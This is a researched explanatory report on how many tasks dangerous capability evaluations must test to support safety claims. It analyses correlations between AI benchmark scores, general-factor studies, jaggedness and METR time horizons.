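# How many tasks a dangerous capability evaluation must sample when AI abilities are weakly correlated

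## What a dangerous capability evaluation samples

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, or let the model cause it unaided. Developers and government institutes run these tests, usually before a model's release, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to work for long periods without supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments base release decisions partly on the results. Many developers have also promised to add safeguards or pause training once a model's abilities cross a stated threshold, which requires testing whether a model has crossed it.

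Every evaluation tests a limited set of tasks, called the capability suite. It is meant to support conclusions about a much larger set, the task universe, which includes both tested and untested tasks. Evaluators therefore have to infer performance on the untested tasks from results on the suite. The number of tasks they need to test depends partly on how strongly different abilities are correlated.

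### Three examples

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Because all twelve runs used the same network, they show how reliably the model breaks into Zero Energy but give little evidence of how it would perform on a network built differently.

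A failure also leaves more to inference than a success does. Astra's successes show that it can compromise at least one well-secured network. Sol's failures don't directly show whether it could compromise networks that AISI did not build, so anyone calling Sol harmless would have to argue that it would fail on those too.

In biology, evaluators cannot run the task they worry about, so they use safe proxy tasks, such as correcting a protocol for a harmless virus instead of growing a dangerous one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on which models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. It also describes uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025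 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that a novice would succeed with a model's help, but they could no longer use their tests to argue that one would not.

The best-known measure of autonomous operation is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, such as 50%. The first version used 170 tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons probably vary greatly across domains. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even an enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best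 models complete almost all of its tasks, so it can no longer measure how much longer a task they could handle.

### Why the sample is small and not random

Nobody can list the whole task universe, because general-purpose models work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers cannot anticipate or test every possible use. Even a list of legitimate work would be long. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) mention a European catalogue of occupational skills with about 14,000 entries. Evaluation suites are much smaller. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes one with 22 short challenges, of which the model solved 20 at least once.

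More tasks would help, but they require money and time, and some would involve prompting the model to take part in dangerous work such as weapons development. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also often get restricted access to the model, little information about it and little time. METR (2026) estimated in a January note that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. METR acknowledges in the same note that the distribution from which it draws its tasks is not well defined.

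How evaluators choose tasks matters at least as much as how many they choose. A pollster can generalise from a thousand voters to a country because the voters were picked at random, but evaluators pick tasks for convenience. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks, the standardised tests researchers use to compare models, favour tasks that are precisely specified, automatically graded, short and cheap to run, and so can overstate or understate what a model does in use. Real tasks often have fuzzy goals and outcomes that are hard to measure, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the obstacles to predicting real-world harm from test results. Kapoor and colleagues respond by using a few long, messy tasks and studying closely what happens, which is more realistic but makes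 the sample even smaller. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone application and published it in Apple's store with one avoidable human intervention.

Even on a tested task, a model may be able to do more than its score shows. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, computing time or extra training. AISI, for example, tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide skill. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model showed and what it could do with better elicitation. *Evals projects I’d like to see*, a 2025 post by a staff member of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, likened current practice to "model whispering" and called the gap between what leading companies and outside testers can elicit significant. Casper and colleagues write that the worst behaviour testers find is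 typically only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### Guessing at the untested tasks

A driving examiner watches someone drive for half an hour and licenses them for every road in the country. Examiners can generalize from such a small sample of a person's driving because human skills tend to be positively correlated. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when those who do better on one task also tend to do better on another. For example, reading and arithmetic scores correlate positively if the best readers in a school are mostly the best at arithmetic as well. When nearly all the tasks in a set correlate positively, a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, may account for much of the shared variation. Someone who does well on a broad intelligence test will probably beat the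 average on a puzzle the test did not contain.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, doubted that abilities are as correlated in AI models as they are in people. In people, he wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood" (quoted in Metz, 2026, *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*). On 25 July 2024 he posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, suggests that the wording probably came from a 2023 paper about a "jagged technological frontier".

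The remark conflates two comparisons. Children get better at almost everything as they grow, so their abilities correlate strongly across ages. Whether adults who excel at one thing also excel at others is a separate question. The same ambiguity applies to models, since a new generation may beat the old one at everything while models of the same generation differ in no consistent way.

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Santa Fe Institute scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Part of the evidence is an experiment in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell also objects to giving models exams designed for humans. These exams assume that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet,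 and when that assumption fails, a pass may predict much less about the candidate's other abilities.

These are good reasons to distrust a single pass, but they are weaker evidence about correlation. A model that makes mistakes when someone rewords a problem is inconsistent at one skill, and the Yale Review essay does not compare how skills vary together across a population of models. Some of the examples are also out of date. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses critics listed in 2024 and early 2025 are gone, though the economist Joshua Gans told Metz that gaps remain and that "we don't always know where the gaps are".

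Jaggedness and weak correlation are in fact different properties. Morris and colleagues define jaggedness against a human baseline, since people are uneven too. For each task *i* they compute *zᵢ*, the number of human standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the human average, cut off at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the spread of those values over *N* tasks:

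*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

where *z̄* is their mean. In a two-task illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stood 1.99 above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives *J* = 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, for *J* = 0.91. A model equally far below people at everything would score zero.

If every model in a family, weak or strong, scored exactly two standard deviations higher in mathematics than in visual puzzles, each would have a jaggedness index of 1. Yet the two scores would correlate perfectly across the family, and an evaluator who knew the offset could calculate one from the other. The anecdotes about strange failures therefore cannot show how safe it is to infer untested abilities from tested ones. Comparing correlations across many models with the same correlations across people is a better test of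 the contrast that Karpathy and Mitchell draw.

### What the suite has to support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue, for instance, that a model is safe to release because it failed every stage of a simulated attack. The number of failures this takes depends on what they are supposed to establish, and there are three quite different candidates:

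1. The model's general level is below some threshold X.
2. The model cannot do one particular task that nobody tested.
3. The model can do none of the tasks in the universe.

A claim about a model's general level concerns an average, so it can be true despite exceptions. If "level" means the share of tasks in the universe that the model can do, a random sample of tasks will estimate it even when the abilities are uncorrelated, but evaluators seldom have a random sample. If "level" means a position on a general factor, the tasks must correlate, because otherwise there is no factor to measure.

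Results on other tasks predict only part of a model's score on an untested task. The rest is task-specific variance, which more tests of other tasks do not remove. For example, Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber capability but does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable kinds of unknown software flaw.

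The claim that a model can do none of the tasks in a universe is false if it can do even one. Suppose a model can do ten tasks in a universe of 1,000. Its general level is 1% and it cannot do 990 of the tasks, but the claim is still false. A random suite of 22 tasks would miss all ten about 80% of the time, and the results would then show only failures. Morris and colleagues make the related point that anyone who monitors only the general floor of ability may be surprised by spikes above it.

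If abilities were perfectly correlated, the order of difficulty were known and elicitation were perfect, a model that failed the easiest task would fail all the others. Real results are less orderly. Irregular grades the challenges in FrontierCyber, its test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, as Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of challenges at the Easy level, 30% at Medium and 39% at Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved an Elite challenge. The small differences may be noise, but below Elite the labels were a poor guide to which challenges Sol would fail.

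In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better capability evaluations and expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million. Its call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, listed the relationships between different capabilities among the things the field did not yet understand. The funder asked how robustly simple, low-dimensional measures predict complex capabilities, whether that relationship changes with a model's size or architecture, and whether researchers can split dangerous capabilities into components to track separately. It hoped that cheap tests could show when an expensive one was worth running and, most ambitiously, predict its result.

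## How closely benchmark scores move together across models

Public leaderboards list the scores of hundreds of models on the same benchmarks. Several researchers have analyzed these scores with tools that psychologists developed for intelligence tests, to check whether abilities correlate less in AI models than in people. The raw benchmark scores correlate more strongly across models than test scores do across people. But a good part of that correlation comes from putting old, weak models in the same sample as new, strong ones.

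### From a table of scores to a general factor

The idea of a general factor goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 called it *g*, for general intelligence. To run the same analysis on AI, researchers treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Suppose five models get these (invented) scores:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
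| B | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The correlation between coding and mathematics can be calculated from how far each model's scores are from the column means, which are 40 in all three columns. Multiplying each model's two deviations and adding the products gives (−20)(−10) + (−10)(0) + (0)(−20) + (10)(10) + (20)(20) = 700. The sum would be 1,000 if the columns agreed perfectly, so the correlation is 0.7. The other two pairs of columns have the same correlation.

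The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. In this example the three weights are equal, so it amounts to the average score. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the total variance is

[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*

which gives (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 80% here. Factor analysis is a close relative that separates out the variance a test shares with no other test. It describes each score as a loading times the general factor, plus a task-specific remainder. In the example every loading is √0.7, about 0.84. The general factor then accounts for 70% of the variance in each score, and the other 30% is task-specific variance.

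The formula gives larger shares for smaller sets of tests, which matters when comparing studies. If every pair of tests correlates at only 0.5, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance with five tests and 52.5% with twenty. Some researchers also report a factor's share of the *common* variance, which excludes task-specific variance, so those percentages are not comparable with shares of the total variance.

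Researchers usually decide how many factors to keep with a parallel analysis, which retains a factor only if it is larger than what random numbers in a table of the same size would produce.

### Higher correlations than in people

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40% to 50%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the first principal component's share at 40% to 60%. Krakauer also cites research in which general factors from separately built sets of human tests correlated above 0.95, so psychologists rank people almost the same way whichever set they use.

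Early work on language models had little data. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), together explained 82% of the variance. They concluded that capabilities "are not monolithic". However, the statistical fit was poor, as expected with barely more models than tasks. The three factors also correlated with each other and with model size (0.70 for comprehension).

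Ilić and Gignac analyzed far more models, starting with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and keeping 591 after removing near-duplicates and withdrawn models. Scores on all twelve tests correlated positively with one another, with a mean correlation of 0.73, and the general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

Scores correlate more strongly across models than across people partly because the model tests are more reliable. A test with few questions, or one taken on a bad day, gives noisy scores, and noise lowers correlations. The typical reliability of the model tests (the consistency of the scores, where 1 means no noise) was 0.97. For the Wechsler test, a standard intelligence test for adults, Ilić and Gignac cite 0.88 from the manual but think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. The model tests were also narrower and included no spatial tasks, so a fairer comparison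 is with the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests, which correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60.

When two tests are equally reliable, the textbook correction for noise is to divide their correlation by that reliability. With the more realistic reliabilities, this raises the Wechsler verbal correlation to between 0.69 and 0.80, but raises the models' correlation only from 0.73 to 0.75. On this rough calculation, the gap between models and people disappears, though nothing suggests that the models' abilities are less correlated than people's.

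The twelve tests also overlapped. Nine came from MMLU, a single collection of exam questions, and three composites of general and professional knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Counting those three as separate tests increases the apparent generality but adds little breadth.

Newer studies with more varied benchmarks still find high correlations. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the research group Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and compared how models ranked on each pair. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark is thus nearly as informative about its rank on a coding benchmark as about its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

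Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it, so the factor accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

The most recent data are in Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*, which uses a leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It had complete scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance. A parallel analysis retained only one factor, because the second component explained much less variance than it would in random data.

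Four of Zhu's benchmarks were meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. These four correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. Dangerous capability evaluations increasingly use long tasks of this kind, so the result suggests that exam-style scores help predict scores on those evaluations. However, Zhu's result is not fully independent of the one from Haznitrama and colleagues, because both used data from the same company, Artificial Analysis, and any peculiarity in how it runs its tests affects both.

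A model that scores near the top of one benchmark usually scores near the top of the others, at least as reliably as a person who does well on one test does well on the next. The premise that AI abilities are weakly correlated is therefore wrong for benchmark scores compared across models. A model's abilities can still be uneven. The post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and models on a common scale, then extends it to four skill axes, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

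### What happens when old and new models share a sample

In the invented table, the columns are positively correlated only because models D and E beat the others at everything. Without them, each pair of columns correlates at −0.5, because A is best at law, B at mathematics and C at coding. If D and E are this year's models and the others are last year's, the correlation of 0.7 mostly reflects overall improvement from one year to the next.

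A milder version of this happens whenever a sample contains models with similar general ability. Suppose the general factor accounts for 80% of the variance in every benchmark, so that any two correlate at 0.8. If we keep only models whose general ability is half as spread out, the variance from general ability falls to a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.2. Task-specific variance stays at 0.2, so the correlation becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5. Halving the spread again lowers the correlation to 0.2. The correlation falls because the models differ less in general ability, even though scores depend on it in the same way as before.

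Human studies mostly avoid the problem because intelligence tests compare people with others their own age. A leaderboard covering several years of AI progress is more like a sample of people ranging from toddlers to graduate students.

Epoch AI warns that the correlations in its own data depend partly on which models each benchmark covers. Scores for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models so far apart rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

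One remedy is to remove the part of each score that a model's size predicts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 4,395 models on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Before this adjustment, the mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve to each task that predicted the score from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The mean correlation fell to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest component's share of the total variance fell from about 62% to 49%, which is within the usual range for people.

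The remaining 0.48 may still reflect some mixing of older and newer models, because parameter count is a fairly crude measure of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data, and the newer one has usually been trained on more and better data.

Kearns argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is little more than a proxy for scale. In a standard factor analysis, one factor held 72% of the common variance and followed model size. Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, replaced it with three large factors holding 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the S-shaped relation and without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Because assuming an S-shaped relation was enough to break up the dominant factor, that factor's disappearance is weak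 evidence that it reflected only size. Parameter count also explained less than half (47%) of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor.

Developers mostly don't publish parameter counts for the leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Zhu fitted a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark, subtracted it, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. This tests whether a model that is good at coding *for its date* is also good at science questions for its date. The first factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

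That estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, which is compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one entry per underlying model, the estimate rose to 24.1 points. A parallel analysis still retained a single factor after the date adjustment, so release dates don't fully explain the general factor. Zhu also stresses that the adjustment removes real improvement along with everything else that changed over time.

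Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares that mean with an unadjusted mean of 0.82, but the 0.82 matches the mean for a different set of eight benchmarks. A 90% share across five benchmarks implies an unadjusted mean of about 0.87, so the adjustment lowered the mean correlation by more than Krakauer's comparison suggests.

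Krakauer also split the models by period, which keeps old and new ones apart without any need to model a trend. On four benchmarks the results were:

- 2019 to February 2023: mean correlation 0.72 (three models)
- March 2023 to March 2024: 0.90 (eight models)
- April to September 2024: 0.73 (seven models)
- September 2024 to 2025: 0.43 (four models)

Krakauer thinks developers all took the same approach in 2023, training ever larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. If that is right, evaluators should be less confident than they were in 2023 when they infer a model's performance on one task from its performance on another.

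I would not put much weight on the last figure, and the paper itself treats it as descriptive.

With four models, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.43 runs from about −0.9 to 0.98. Even the earlier decline, from 0.90 to 0.73, is based on only eight models for the first figure and seven for the second. Ceiling effects may also explain the falling correlations. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, as they increasingly did on the older ones, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if the models have not become more specialised.

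Krakauer's second piece of evidence for specialisation is that, after removing the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that progress in one ability comes partly at the expense of another. But removing the component produces negative correlations even without such a trade-off. When the first component is close to a plain average, the remainders for each model must sum to roughly zero, and *k* such remainders correlate at −1/(*k* − 1) on average. For five benchmarks that is −0.25, almost exactly the mean Krakauer found. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53.

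After adjusting for scale or date, the mean correlations are 0.48 in Kearns's data and 0.71 in Krakauer's, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. An evaluator who sees a new generation of models beat the old one on tested tasks can use the unadjusted correlation to judge whether it will also do better on untested ones. The adjusted correlation is more relevant to comparing two models from the same month, where the leader on the tested tasks may well trail on others.

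### Why there is a general factor at all

Psychologists have argued for a century about what causes the general factor, *g*, in people. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and later writers proposed processing speed or a particular brain network. Others, as Krakauer recounts, deny that it has a single cause. In one account, each test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them. In another, growth in one ability aids growth in others during development. The same correlations between test scores are consistent with all of these accounts.

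Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for AI in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes unrelated work. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things, so scores still rise together and benchmark tables look much the same as in a deep world.

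In Epoch AI's data, the first component, the general factor, explained about half the variance. That is less than in the studies above, perhaps because the benchmarks included video, games and computer use. The evidence for a second component was weak, with a borderline result in a parallel analysis. This component had positive weights on tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35), and negative weights on video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark (−0.26).

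This component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. The five lowest all came from OpenAI. Since the component is independent of general capability, a high score means that a model was better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its overall level would suggest.

Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, and I think that is the right weight to give it.

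 It is one borderline component, and it describes models that have since been replaced.

Burnell and colleagues found something similar in 29 older models. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). A single general ability would not produce that pattern, but with so few models, differences between the two groups other than instruction tuning could.

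Developers pay heavily for specialised training material, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, which also suggests that good training does not automatically improve every ability. But Epoch AI notes that the gains from this material might still carry over widely.

A better test would use a task that developers have not trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. Such tasks are hard to identify because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which creates a selection effect.

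Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* presents positions from an undisclosed game, each with a single best move. A program generates the positions by playing random games, and Epoch AI withholds the prompts, example positions and transcripts so that nobody can identify the game. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that models have improved at these puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on the game. On a large programming benchmark, models also do nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones.

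Both results count against the most extreme contingent view, in which nothing improves without its own training. They are weaker evidence about tasks far from anything in training, because a puzzle with one best move resembles chess and a rare programming language resembles a common one. Epoch AI considers it an open question how far the gains extend, especially to tasks where success is hard to check.

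Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, had almost no correlation (0.09) with that average when the models received the puzzles as images. With so few models, this result is only suggestive, but it shows how a strong general factor can coexist with a task that it hardly predicts.

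Training experiments would be more decisive than any leaderboard. A developer could train copies of one model on different subjects and measure what else improves. In the deep world, extra mathematics training that raised the underlying ability would also raise scores in biology and hacking, while in the contingent world most of the gain would stay in mathematics. Existing models built for one purpose don't always follow the leaderboard pattern. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index despite being very capable in its own domain.

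This difference matters in practice for dangerous capabilities. Benchmarks mostly cover skills that customers want, and in the contingent world the correlation among those skills partly reflects what developers choose to pay for. Hacking is close to ordinary programming, so it would probably improve with commercial coding skill in either world. Few customers pay for help with culturing a dangerous virus, and a developer may remove material on this from the training data. In the contingent world, a model could therefore be much worse at this task than its general score suggests. Training it on the missing material later could make it much better at the task while barely changing its general score.

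## How well one task predicts another for the same model

A benchmark score is an average, often over hundreds of questions, and averaging removes most of the variation specific to single questions. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even when single questions barely correlate. Suppose that, across many models, success on any two questions correlates at 0.04. In an average of 100 questions, the shared part of the variance stays at 0.04, while the part specific to single questions shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.96 to 0.0096. Two such averages with no questions in common then correlate at 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0096), or about 0.8, which is close to the mean correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on the July 2026 leaderboard.

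Strong correlations between benchmarks don't show that a model that passes one task will pass another, because a task such as culturing a particular virus is more like a single question than a benchmark.

### Ranking models and predicting one model

Suppose three models have these (invented) success rates, in percent, on four tasks:

| Model | Fix a bug | Count objects in a photo | Solve an equation | Read a floor plan |
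|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 10 | 70 | 20 |
| Middle | 70 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| New | 80 | 30 | 90 | 40 |

New scores higher than Middle, and Middle scores higher than Old, on every task, so every pair of tasks has a correlation of 1 and a single task is enough to rank the models.

Predicting where New will succeed is harder. An evaluator who has tested only New, and only on the first three tasks, has scores of 80, 30 and 90. Their average is 67, but New reads floor plans correctly only 40% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know how hard floor plans are for models. Old and Middle score 20 and 30 on them, ten points apart as on every other task, which suggests a score of 40 for New. If no model has ever tried a floor plan, the evaluator can say only that New will probably do better than Middle would.

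Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its general capability index.

To predict which tasks a model will complete, an evaluator needs to know how difficult each task is for models. The two obvious sources of this information are other models' results and people's experience.

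### Whether models find the same tasks hard

METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), measured how similar task difficulty is across models. The researchers ran each model about eight times on each task to get its success rate, then correlated the success rates of each pair of models across the tasks. The average correlation over all pairs was 0.71.

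Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because the tasks take skilled people anywhere from one second to 30 hours, and nearly every model does better on the short ones. METR predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the task's length:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

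Kwa and colleagues measured what task length and model ability leave unexplained by calculating an "excess success rate", which is the observed success rate minus the predicted rate, divided by the predicted rate. A model that succeeds 60% of the time where the formula predicts 40% has an excess of 0.5. These excesses correlated at 0.38 between models, so models share some difficulties that task length doesn't explain. The correlation is rough because dividing by a small prediction produces extreme values. If the formula predicts 2%, one success in eight runs gives an excess of 5.25.

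One shared difficulty seems to be what METR calls messiness. METR checked the longer tasks for 16 properties common in real work, such as an environment that changes while the model is working, or mistakes it cannot undo. Each additional property was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. METR chose the properties partly because it expected them to be hard for models, so the effect may be smaller for later models.

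METR's calculation compares rows of a table like the one above, such as Old's four success rates with New's four, so neither 0.71 nor 0.38 is an inter-task correlation. That would require comparing columns, to see whether the models that are better at fixing bugs are also better at counting objects.

In the invented table both correlations equal 1, but one can easily be high while the other is near zero. Three equally able models might all score about 70, 20, 80 and 30 on the four tasks, with random differences of a point or two. Their rows would correlate almost perfectly, since all three do badly on counting. Their columns would hardly correlate, because a model that happens to be a point ahead on one task is no more likely to be ahead on another. Putting METR's 0.71 into a formula that calls for an inter-task correlation would give a meaningless answer about how many tasks a suite needs.

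Squaring the 0.71 correlation gives 0.50, so one model's results typically predict about half of the variation in another model's success from task to task. This is useful to an evaluator who has already run an older model on the same tasks.

The other half includes real differences between models. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and traced each of 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to the first error that decided the attempt. The three strongest models on the test had different weak spots. One made 21 of the 33 errors in imagining a rotation, fold or cut. Another made 19 of the 39 errors in which a model read the layout correctly but checked a simpler property than the puzzle required.

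Some of the weak correlation between tasks comes from inconsistency within one model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 school science questions to 15 models under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Which questions a model got right depended a good deal on the set-up. The reliability of a single set-up was at most 0.65, which is roughly the correlation between a model's pattern of right and wrong answers under one set-up and its pattern under another. Results on one set of questions are unlikely to predict results on a different set any better. However, the best of these models had only 7 billion parameters, and leading models may be more consistent.

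### Human difficulty as a guide

Most evaluators have a rough sense of how hard a task is for a person, and this is a good guide to how often models succeed at it on average. In METR's data, the logarithm of the time people need for a task explains about 80% of the variation across tasks in models' average success rate.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used a formula much like METR's but estimated each task's difficulty only from which models had solved it. These estimates still closely tracked the logarithm of the time people took, with an *R*² (the share of variance explained) of 0.81. The human times came from METR's tasks, so this is a second analysis of much the same data rather than independent confirmation.

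The *R*² of 0.81 depends on the enormous range of task lengths, just as the correlations between benchmarks depend on mixing old and new models. If the tasks were spread evenly from one second to 30 hours on a logarithmic scale, this *R*² would leave a typical error of about a factor of four in either direction. Among tasks as hard for models as an average one-hour task, some would take a person 15 minutes and others more than four hours. Human time does little to predict which of two one-hour tasks a model will fail, even though it easily separates a ten-second task from a ten-hour one.

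Kwa and colleagues tested models on tasks taken from METR's own software projects. The easiest task for the staff who maintained the code was "Issue 11", which required simple comments in ten Python files and took the maintainers less than five minutes. Models failed it in all 30 runs.

A skilled contractor who did not know the code needed more than an hour and a half for Issue 11, which makes the failure less surprising. On these tasks, contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the models' success rates were roughly in line with the contractors' times. Any claim that a task is "hard for people" therefore needs to specify which people, and a dangerous task that a specialist finds routine may not match either group well.

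In a second experiment, METR modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of local files. It replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and stopped telling the searcher which report to look in. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

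The 16-point gain could be partly luck, since there were only about a hundred runs in all. But a change that doubled the work for people did not visibly hurt the model's performance, and the reason would have been hard to guess without reading the transcripts.

Results from earlier models, where they exist, avoid this problem. But Liu and colleagues, working with a set of hacking challenges, had to leave out those that no model had solved, because a task that every model fails could be slightly or vastly too hard. Evaluators looking for a new dangerous ability often face tasks that no model has solved.

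### What people expect after seeing one answer

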